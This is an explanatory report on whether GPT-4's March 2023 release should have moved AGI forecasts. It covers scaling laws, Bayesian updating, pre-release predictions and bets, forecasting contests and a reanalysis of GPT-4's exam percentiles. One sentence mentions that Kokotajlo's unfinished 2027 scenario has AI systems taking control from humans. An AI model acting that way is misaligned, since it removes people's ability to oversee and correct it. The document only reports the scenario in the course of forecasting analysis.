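# GPT-4's March 2023 release as evidence about when AGI will arrive

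## GPT-4 and how one release can change an AGI forecast

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and many people then moved their expected date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier. Whether GPT-4 gave them good reason to do so depends partly on the model and partly on what they already knew about earlier models and would have expected from the next one.

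### The model and its release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the type of neural network OpenAI had used for the whole GPT series since 2018. It accepts text and images and returns text. OpenAI first pre-trained the model on a very large body of public and licensed text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI then tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare sample answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The tuning made the model easier to direct but did little for its knowledge, since the pre-trained and tuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

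OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the release, gives August 2022 as the month training finished. It is a little unclear what "finished" means here. Robert_AIZI (2023) pointed out in *GPT-4*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the release, that OpenAI also claimed to have kept improving the model after that date. Pre-training probably ended in August, with tuning continuing into the following March. Some outsiders had access well before the public did. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting external experts to probe the model, and it engaged more than 50 in all.

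A much larger group had used GPT-4 without knowing it. On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search chatbot ran on GPT-4. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported the company's statement that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version, so the public first used GPT-4 in early February. OpenAI's 14 March announcement, *GPT-4*, offered text input to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, through a waiting list, to software developers. Image input was initially limited to a single partner.

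OpenAI withheld most of what an outside forecaster would have wanted to know about GPT-4. The technical report omits the model's size, hardware, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Observers in March 2023 therefore had to guess what resources and methods had produced the results. Compute mattered to their forecasts because a strong result from a small increase would have been far more surprising than the same result from a huge one.

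OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) described it as a tuned version of a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. The public saw two new systems within four months, but OpenAI had trained the models behind both by the end of summer 2022, so the impression of speed came partly from the release schedule. One commenter on Robert_AIZI's summary counted from GPT-3's release in 2020 and concluded that progress had slowed, because GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 after one year, while GPT-4 had taken three more and seemed to him no larger an improvement. Robert_AIZI replied that the answer depends on the metric, and conceded that he had based his remark about undiminished progress on his sense of how many years were left until AGI.

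### AGI and AGI timelines

In this report, AGI means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Other definitions are in use, and some of them describe a different event. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the term has been a constantly moving goalpost, and propose that an AGI is an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10 percent of a total score. Their target is lower than the one used here in one respect, since a well-educated adult is not a skilled specialist in every field. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that their definition never settles whether good performance on request is enough or whether the system must also be able to act on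 its own.

An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. People usually quote the median, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, but the spread around it can be very wide. In October 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that aggregates predictions, had a median of 2039, with a 10% chance of AGI before 2025 and a 10% chance of it after 2193.

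As of January 2023, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, included ten such distributions. The table shows six of them.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (model) | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors (model) | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
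| Samotsvety (a team of forecasters) | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Ajeya Cotra (personal view) | 15% | 60% | 2040 |

Epoch AI warned that the forecasts in the table have slightly different targets. Some concern AGI and others "transformative AI", which means AI with a very large effect on the economy and society. That difference alone can change the forecast date. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, later arrived at a personal median twelve years earlier than the model's median in the table. One of her reasons was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which isn't evidence about AI progress. The percentages are also rougher than they look, because Epoch AI filled some gaps with a fitted curve.

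### Scaling laws and three positions in early 2023

Much of the disagreement about dates turned on what happens when developers make the same kind of model larger. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, called its loss, to the compute, size or data that went into training. The version in OpenAI's technical report is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, L is the final loss, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The gains are regular but each one costs more than the last. If b were −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11 percent. The formula gives the error in predicting text. It contains no term for usefulness, and no one can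 read off from it the loss at which a model would amount to AGI.

In early 2023, people with short timelines thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by about 2035. They typically thought that existing methods, with much more compute and some refinement, would probably be enough, and that companies would quickly pay for the compute. Few forecasts with a published derivation put AGI that early. None of the ten in Epoch AI's review had a median before 2039. However, Epoch AI deliberately left out forecasts that were less fully explained, and it named one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for predicting early dates, as an example.

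The long-timeline view was that AGI was unlikely before about 2050, and the best-known argument for it was based on compute. Cotra's biological anchors model starts from quantities such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, or the computation evolution performed to produce the brain. It uses these to guess how much compute it would take to train a transformative system. The guesses range from about 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime estimate, to 10^52, at the high end of the evolutionary one. The model then projects when someone could afford each amount, assuming cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and a growing willingness to spend, and weights the results. Its median is 2052, near the early end of the long-timeline view.

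In this reasoning, language models keep improving without stalling, and the date is late because the required compute is expensive. *Ajeya Cotra*, a retrospective essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the forecasting model with correctly predicting the effect of scale and the current AI boom, though the essay's author no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

Scaling sceptics hold that larger language models of the same kind will not lead to AGI, because they lack something that greater size won't supply. They disputed the hypothesis that more computing power will keep producing more powerful systems. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that many predictions rely on this hypothesis. A sceptic who expects the missing ingredient to be found soon can still have an early median forecast for AGI, but many had late ones because nobody can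 predict when an unknown discovery will be made.

A sceptic and a compute-based forecaster could therefore both have predicted AGI in 2055 in January 2023 and still have disagreed about the next model. The compute-based forecaster would have expected a larger model to do better on most tests, including tests of reasoning. The sceptic might have expected better recall and smoother prose, but the same failures on unfamiliar problems. A model that did much better on unfamiliar problems would leave the compute-based forecaster's date roughly unchanged but give the sceptic reason to revise. Conversely, people with short timelines and people with long, compute-based timelines had medians decades apart but largely agreed about what the next model would look like. They disagreed about how many more such advances AGI would require.

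### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how far a belief should move after a new observation. In its odds form it reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose a household thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a pipe under the garden leaks, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then the water bill rises by a third. Such a rise occurs in 60 percent of months with a leak and 10 percent of months without one, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The new odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. In a dry summer, when everyone waters the lawn, the same rise occurs in 95 percent of months with a leak and 90 percent of months without one. The likelihood ratio is then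 barely above 1, and the probability of a leak goes from 20 to 21 percent. The rise is almost no evidence of a leak in a dry summer because the household would have expected it anyway.

The same applies to a new model. If the people who expect AGI soon and the people who expect it late both thought a result nearly certain, the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1, and the result gives no reason to move from one view to the other, however impressive it is.

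The same rule can also lower an estimate. If the household's bill had not risen in an ordinary month, the chance of a leak would have dropped from 20 to 10 percent. The two possible new estimates, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, average exactly the original 20 percent. Someone who would move their AGI forecast earlier after a strong model must therefore be prepared to move it later after a weak one, and anyone who can already foresee that the next release will shorten their timeline should shorten it now.

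A person's forecast of the probability of AGI by a given year is a weighted average of the probabilities under each hypothesis they take seriously, where the weights are how likely they think each hypothesis is. News can change the weights, as when a sceptic starts to doubt that current methods lack something essential. It can also change the forecast under a single hypothesis. Someone who reasons from compute, for example, should expect AGI sooner on learning that companies are spending faster than they had assumed. GPT-4's test results mainly affected the weights. The figures OpenAI withheld included those that would have directly informed the compute-based forecast.

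The probabilities in the ratio depend on what a person already knows, so the size of a justified update differs between observers. OpenAI's staff and outside testers learned little about the model's abilities on 14 March, while someone who had never used a chatbot learned a great deal. For a regular ChatGPT user, who fell in between, the relevant probability is that of GPT-4 given ChatGPT, because the two systems were not independent evidence. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the computing system that it then used for GPT-4. It would be a mistake to count the surprise of ChatGPT's November release in full and then count it again in March.

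Two well-informed readers reacted very differently to GPT-4 in the comments under Robert_AIZI's summary. Robert_AIZI wrote that his estimate of the years left until AGI was still shrinking rapidly. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had long argued for the importance of scale, thought GPT-4 looked like the obvious sequel one might have predicted in May 2020, and was puzzled that three years of work by strong researchers had not produced more.

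### The tests that forecasters could bet on

Applying the rule to GPT-4 requires results to which people had assigned probabilities in advance. Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, are the most convenient, and three benchmarks recur in the record. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems that require a worked-out final answer, which makes guessing nearly useless. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions that match a written description, and a solution counts only if the code passes a set of automatic checks. Forecasters had made numerical forecasts for MMLU and MATH in particular well before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

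## What people with short and long timelines predicted before March 2023

Several people who had taken a public position on when AGI would arrive also described the language models they expected in the next few years, and some bet money on their predictions. They wrote before GPT-4's release, so comparing their predictions with the model doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

### Kokotajlo's history of the future

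In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of AI from 2022 to 2026 as though it had already happened. He published it on 6 August 2021, nineteen months before GPT-4's release. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 he could, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. In a comment he added after ChatGPT's launch, he said that his median date for AGI when he wrote the piece had been about 2029.

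In the entry for 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models of about the same size that have also learned from images and video and been tuned to answer questions or chat. People enjoy the chatbots and will pay for them, but intellectuals think they are shallow, and they aren't much use for anything important. By 2023 the largest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Each takes a year to train and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers are finding it hard to go much bigger. Excitement is extreme, and investors fund start-ups whose products mostly don't work yet. Commentators argue over whether the models have common sense. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect some point of no return by 2030.

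GPT-4 fits most of this, although outsiders couldn't check its size and cost in March 2023 because OpenAI kept them secret. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), one reader grades the essay claim by claim. The reader judged seven of nine claims about 2022 correct, one ambiguous or partly correct, and one wrong. Of ten claims about 2023, five were judged correct, four ambiguous or partly correct, and one wrong. Some of the errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. Kokotajlo predicted that AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but AI first beat humans at it in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out.

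Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take his judgement about AI seriously, but it is much weaker support for the 2029 date. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI in 20 years or more had found the story about right without seeing where it led. He argued that if they imagined the events actually happening, they would recognise strong evidence that something drastic was close. His unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI systems taking control from humans. But his argument depends mostly on the later entries, in which AI assistants finally do serious economic work. A popular, expensive and unreliable chatbot in 2023 was equally compatible with AGI in 2029 and in 2050.

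### What the compute-based view implied

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent, and worked out the likelihood ratio that this move implies:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

In other words, she treated everything she had seen and thought since 2020 as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

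Little of that factor came from the performance of new models. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and she put three other changes to her reasoning after the lowered bar for what counts as transformative. She no longer thought that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills efficiently, which would have required very expensive training. She gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She also allowed for research to speed up as investment grew and as AI took over parts of the work. After these, she mentioned that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that some benchmark results had come faster than forecasters predicted. Her last reason was that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low.

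Cotra's framework predicted almost nothing specific about a model released in 2023. It has no scale for the abilities of systems that come before a transformative one. Cotra illustrated this gap by asking how well a mouse would write code if breeders had spent millennia selecting mice for coding. She wrote that she would probably have deferred to professional forecasters about particular near-term achievements.

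Cotra's framework rested on the premise that larger networks would keep improving. She had given an 80 percent chance that the methods of 2020, with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, could produce a transformative system. If GPT-4 had been barely better than GPT-3.5, that would have counted against the premise. A strong GPT-4 was expected under the premise, and when deep learning kept improving between 2020 and 2022, Cotra had described her gain in confidence as modest.

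Her one definite prediction was that models would not soon learn complicated new skills as efficiently as people do. She would have been surprised by a model that trained on several video games and could then learn to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or by one that became good at language after reading only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime. GPT-4 did neither, and OpenAI's technical report says that it does not learn from experience. But she had expected more commercial use of language models by 2022 than she saw, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. ChatGPT and GPT-4 later provided some of that use.

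Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she assumed that better algorithms would add about 30 percent a year to what a given amount of computation can achieve, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, according to the same post. An error that large matters a great deal for predicting when AGI will arrive. GPT-4's test results alone could not have revealed it in March 2023, because finding it also required knowing how much computation OpenAI had used.

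### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance at more than 30 percent that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Its author urged the leaders of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk among other causes, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They named seven milestones:

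1. A model, or several combined, scores above 80 percent on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU.
2. A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices.
3. A model scores above 90 percent on MATH without a calculator.
4. A model solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, where only a single answer that passes every test case counts.
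5. An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.
6. A robot reliably washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, without breakages and at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Tomás B., a LessWrong user, accepted, with each side staking $500. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, they offered 3:1 odds in their own favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500. They would make money on average from the second bet if their chance of winning was above 25 percent, and Barnett said when he announced it that he personally expected to lose.

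Barnett's confidence fell well before GPT-4's release. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics, scored about 50 percent on MATH. The previous record was 6.9 percent. Barnett then put his chances of winning at about 50 percent for 2026 and 25 percent for 2030. He downloaded the problems and found that a large share were routine. He had also learned that a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had set the old record, so it greatly understated what existing systems could do. He concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, and he moved his AGI median by only a few years. A commenter who had bet against him replied that if language models had had this ability all along, Barnett should shorten his timelines considerably. The commenter offered to replace MATH with something harder, but Barnett declined because he didn't know of a good substitute.

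Barnett announced on 4 November 2022 that he would probably lose the bet. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Barnett did not think he had already lost when he conceded. The milestone required more than 80 percent in every MMLU subject, and he doubted that GPT-4 had managed that, although it averaged 86.4 percent. He conceded because he thought a loss was very likely and preferred to settle early. The timing of his concession makes GPT-4 look more decisive than it was, because he had already expected to lose for four months.

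Barnett also wrote a retrospective, which he cited when he conceded. He called the bet a really bad one, even for someone with medium or long timelines, and explained what was wrong with nearly every milestone, though he still thought he had been right about the dishes. The trend on MMLU already pointed above 90 percent within a few years. Training compute had been doubling every six months and would cross the billion-dollar threshold if that continued for another three and a half years. He estimated that about 80 percent of the MATH problems needed little insight. Programs could pass the test cases in APPS without being correct. The Olympiad medal was perhaps easier than he had assumed, and 100,000 miles was not very far, since most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime.

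Barnett may have been too hard on himself about MMLU. One reader replied that ordinary people average only about 35 percent on it and that GPT-3 had scored about 45, so 80 percent was a demanding target. But none of his criticisms depended on GPT-4. Anyone could have made most of them in April 2022 by looking at the benchmark questions and the published trends, and he was surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against him.

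Other commenters had objected from the start that the bet did not contradict the claim it was meant to answer. The post put the probability of dangerous AI within three to seven years at a little over 30 percent. Taking the 2026 bet at even odds made sense only for someone who thought it more than 50 percent likely that at least two milestones would be met by then. For the 2030 bet, the threshold was 75 percent. Someone could therefore believe the 30 percent claim and sensibly refuse both bets. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so someone who gave AGI a 30 percent chance should give them a much higher one. His argument holds for the exam milestones, but less clearly for the robot and the car, because several commenters, including the original poster, could imagine an AI that was dangerous when acting through a computer but still bad at driving.

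The small number of takers is also weak evidence of what people believed, because a person who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has less use for winnings paid in 2030, and the taker of the longer bet had to risk $1,500 for nearly eight years to gain $500.

Some readers objected that giving even odds to such milestones by 2026 was already a short-timeline view. Barnett disagreed. He saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and noted that since 2012 AI had done well on one benchmark after another while researchers kept inventing harder ones. After he conceded, a commenter told him he should now shorten his timelines again, but he declined. He said that over two years his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AGI defined as scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AGI defined as radically transforming the human condition. He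 had already reached the 2047 figure before GPT-4. He thought regulation, war and other setbacks might well delay that transformation even after very impressive software existed.

### Marcus's seven predictions

Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and prominent scaling sceptic, published *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* at the end of December 2022. He guaranteed that the new model would blow people's minds and eclipse ChatGPT. He knew several people who had tried it, all of whom were impressed. He had also heard that its architecture was essentially the same as GPT-3's, so he inferred that it would still lack an internal model of how the world works. His seven predictions are mostly about the flaws he expected to remain.

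| What Marcus predicted | Did GPT-4 bear it out? | Would a short-timeline view have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will make many glaring errors that are hard to anticipate. | Yes; OpenAI itself warned that the model was not fully reliable. | Yes |
| 2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable, especially in long problems, though it will solve many items from older tests. | Yes, on both counts. | Yes, for a 2023 model |
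| 3. Fluent falsehoods will be common and easy to induce, and safeguards will be too weak or too strong. | Largely; OpenAI reported fewer falsehoods than from GPT-3.5, but they persisted. | Yes |
| 4. Programmers won't be able to connect its output reliably to other software. | Unclear; Microsoft had already built its search chatbot on it, but outputs stayed hard to predict. | In part |
| 5. It won't by itself be AGI, drive a car reliably, or give a robot anything like general household skills. | Yes | Yes |
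| 6. Making AI reliably follow human values will remain an unsolved problem. | Yes; OpenAI's own safety document described biased and harmful output. | Yes |
| 7. Scaling will help only up to a point, and trustworthy AGI will need built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. | One model could not settle this. | Mostly no |

Five of the seven predictions therefore barely distinguish people with short timelines from people with long ones. In Kokotajlo's story, the chatbots of 2022 are erratic and most of the applications of 2023 fail. Even in 2024, the models make dumb mistakes, and the notes they write to themselves during long tasks drift into gibberish. He expected all this and still put AGI at about 2029. His story differs from the fourth prediction only in degree, because some of the applications in it work.

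These predictions described GPT-4 well, and their accuracy is weak evidence against short timelines. Suppose a person with short timelines had given a 10 percent chance that GPT-4 would be free of such failures, and a sceptic 1 percent. The failures then had probabilities of 90 and 99 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who had thought the two views equally probable would now give the short-timeline view about 48 percent. If GPT-4 had been free of such failures, the ratio would have been 0.10 / 0.01, or 10, in favour of short timelines.

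It is hard to say much more about the first three predictions because Marcus gave no probabilities or thresholds. A "significant number" of errors could mean failing one question in two or one in a hundred. His wording would have fitted a GPT-4 much weaker or much stronger than the real one.

The seventh prediction is the one that a person with short timelines might have disputed, but the views overlapped there too. Marcus expected that within a decade, maybe much less, the field would move from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques. Kokotajlo similarly wrote that in 2025 developers would lose interest in making models bigger and would build systems in which a large model is one component. Cotra thought that transformative AI would quite likely include search or a way to look up stored text. Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed with Marcus about whether the extra parts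 had to contain explicit knowledge, with a world model at the core, and about how long it would take to find them. GPT-4's release did not directly test either question.

### Forecasting contests on MMLU and MATH

Unlike Marcus and Kokotajlo, forecasters in the contests gave probabilities for exact scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they expected 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU. The results were 50.3 and about 68 percent, both far into the upper tails of their distributions. Steinhardt himself had thought the MATH forecasts aggressive. He also paid the Samotsvety team for a separate MATH forecast, and the 2022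 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Much of the surprise at how well language models did on exams therefore came in the summer of 2022, before the public had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4. Forecasters who paid attention adjusted their predictions. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own probability distributions for the record MMLU and MATH scores in June 2023. The MMLU record that June was GPT-4's 86.4 percent, which fell at his 66th percentile, so he had given about a one-in-three chance of a higher score. The MATH record was 69.6 percent, at his 41st percentile, slightly below his median forecast.

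GPT-4 was only partly responsible for the second figure, which came from researchers who had given it further training on mathematics. Steinhardt guessed that about 11 points of the 18-point gain since his forecast came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than the previous record-holder. He attributed about 8 more to training on worked solutions and subtracted one for a smaller amount of specialised mathematical data. For MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, though he thought he had slightly underestimated how much scaling would help.

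The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day were very similar to Steinhardt's but a little more optimistic about progress, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, even though their questions stayed open until 14 August. In July their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent, which looked too low because, as Steinhardt pointed out at the time, combining two published methods would give about 74 percent. GPT-4's MMLU score landed far outside their distribution, while the MATH result fell within the range they predicted. The website may have contributed to the error, as forecasters in the first round had complained that it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. One participant later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

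A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), asked its participants about both scores and AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, and Hadshar (2023) reports on it in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. They debated in teams and stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

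The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. This target is easier than AGI as this report defines it. To meet it, a system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions across many expert fields, do well on interview-level programming problems and learn one old video game. A survey at the end of the tournament asked about AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour. The superforecasters put the chance of this by 2070 at only 13 percent, and the experts put it at 25 percent. Hadshar notes that the forecasters' answers look inconsistent. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

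The superforecasters, who had the longer timelines, also expected lower benchmark scores. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, so GPT-4 could not settle those forecasts in 2023, but the groups can be compared. In the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the MATH record would be above 55 percent in 2024, apparently because many had missed the Minerva result of 50 percent. The AI experts had not missed it, and their final median for 2024 was 80 percent, almost the same as Steinhardt's. By August 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the 2024 record on MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MATH the chances were 25 and 15 percent.

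Metaculus fits the same pattern, with an earlier median date and higher expected scores than either XPT group. So the groups that expected AGI later also tended to expect lower scores, which is a reason to think GPT-4 should have moved the superforecasters more than the Metaculus crowd. But three groups would be in the same order on two unrelated questions one time in six by chance. The dates also come from small numbers of people, only nine of them AI specialists, and the definitions of AGI differ. Knowledge of the field could also explain the association. Someone who had read about Minerva would raise their MATH forecast, and might have a shorter timeline for other reasons.

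Two benchmark results on one date are weak evidence of anyone's skill in forecasting AI. If the results were independent, a forecaster whose 90 percent ranges contain the answer only 60 percent of the time would still capture both 36 percent of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least one 19 percent of the time. But the results were not independent, because both depended on GPT-4. Hypermind's miss deserves more weight than this arithmetic suggests, since the score was far outside its forecast and the platform had missed on both benchmarks the year before.

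### Where the expectations coincided

The people in this record disagreed most about exam scores, but they did not split neatly by whether their timelines were short or long. Cotra had a model with a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, but she had no reason to expect low scores. Barnett had long timelines and bet on slow progress, then decided that his view had never required slow progress. People agreed much more about the general character of a 2023 model, as the table shows.

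| Position | Abilities expected | Weaknesses expected | What would come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Larger models that accept images as well as text; popular chatbots; no scores given | Erratic conversation; most applications fail | Assistants that do serious work by 2026; AGI around 2029 |
| Compute-based (Cotra, 2022) | Continued gains from scale; no scores given | No efficient learning of complicated new skills | More computation and better algorithms; transformative AI around 2040 |
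| Long timelines with slow benchmarks (Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022) | At most one of seven milestones by 2026, as an even bet | Robots and self-driving cars remain unreliable | High scores well before AI transforms the economy |
| Scaling sceptic (Marcus, 2022) | A larger model that impresses everyone and solves many older test items | Falsehoods, unreliable reasoning, unpredictable errors | A shift towards systems with explicit knowledge; no date for AGI |
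| XPT superforecasters (Hadshar) | Lower MMLU and MATH scores than AI experts expected | No forecast comparable to the others | "Advanced AI" around 2060 |
| Where they coincide | Kokotajlo, Cotra and Marcus all expected larger models to be more capable | Kokotajlo and Marcus both expected an impressive but unreliable model | None expected AGI in 2023 |

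## Exam results and what they measure

OpenAI featured exams prominently in its announcement, and forecasters had disagreed about exams more than any other subject. The scores can support an earlier AGI date only if GPT-4 used more than recall to earn them and if passing an exam is evidence that a program can do the related work.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used either the most recent publicly available official past papers or practice papers from study guides it had bought. For most multiple-choice exams it obtained two papers. It used one to work out how to present the questions, then ran the held-out paper once for the final score. Each prompt included worked answers to similar questions, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. It had one attempt at each written answer. Contractors with relevant grading experience marked the essays, and OpenAI marked the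 other written answers against official guidelines.

OpenAI then combined the scores from each part, following the real examiners' method as closely as it could, and looked up what share of human candidates had scored lower. It also searched the training data for the exam questions. Where it found some, it calculated a second score without them and reported the lower of the two.

The GPT-3.5 model in the table was the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, so the table shows GPT-4's gain over a system the public already had. AP exams are American exams that test high school students on college-level material and are graded from 1 to 5. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates the entrants, and the AMC 10 is a mathematics contest for school students.

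| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 (about 90th percentile) | 213/400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 163/170 (about 80th) | 147/170 (about 25th) |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 (about 54th) | 4/6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
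| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| AMC 10 | 30/150 (6th–12th) | 36/150 (10th–19th) |
| MMLU | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% |

The gains were very uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the two English exams or the GRE essays, and it solved no problems in about half of the simulated Codeforces contests. It scored lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, but only by one question out of 25. GPT-4 got five right, which is the average result of blind guessing among five options. On the AMC 12, the version for older pupils, it scored 60, double GPT-3.5's 30.

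MMLU has thousands of questions, so luck affects its scores much less. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5 and 75.2 percent for the best earlier system, which had extra training for such tests. OpenAI also had the questions machine-translated into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 beat the best English score of any earlier model.

### The "top 10 percent" bar exam score

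GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many American states use, attracted the most attention. Half of the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a centre at Stanford University, ran the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test-takers, but its technical report gives no source for that percentile.

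Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, went looking for one. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The closest thing he found was a footnote in a draft paper by the people who had run the test, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. GPT-4's rank falls a long way when the comparison group changes:

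| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had no published distribution for the last two groups, so he estimated one. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and he inferred its spread from the pass rate in New York. About 62 percent of that curve lies below GPT-4's score, and about 31 percent lies below 270, the most common pass mark. The share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 outscored is therefore

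(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45 percent

Martínez's abstract gives 48 percent, but in his own conversion table that figure belongs to a score of 300.

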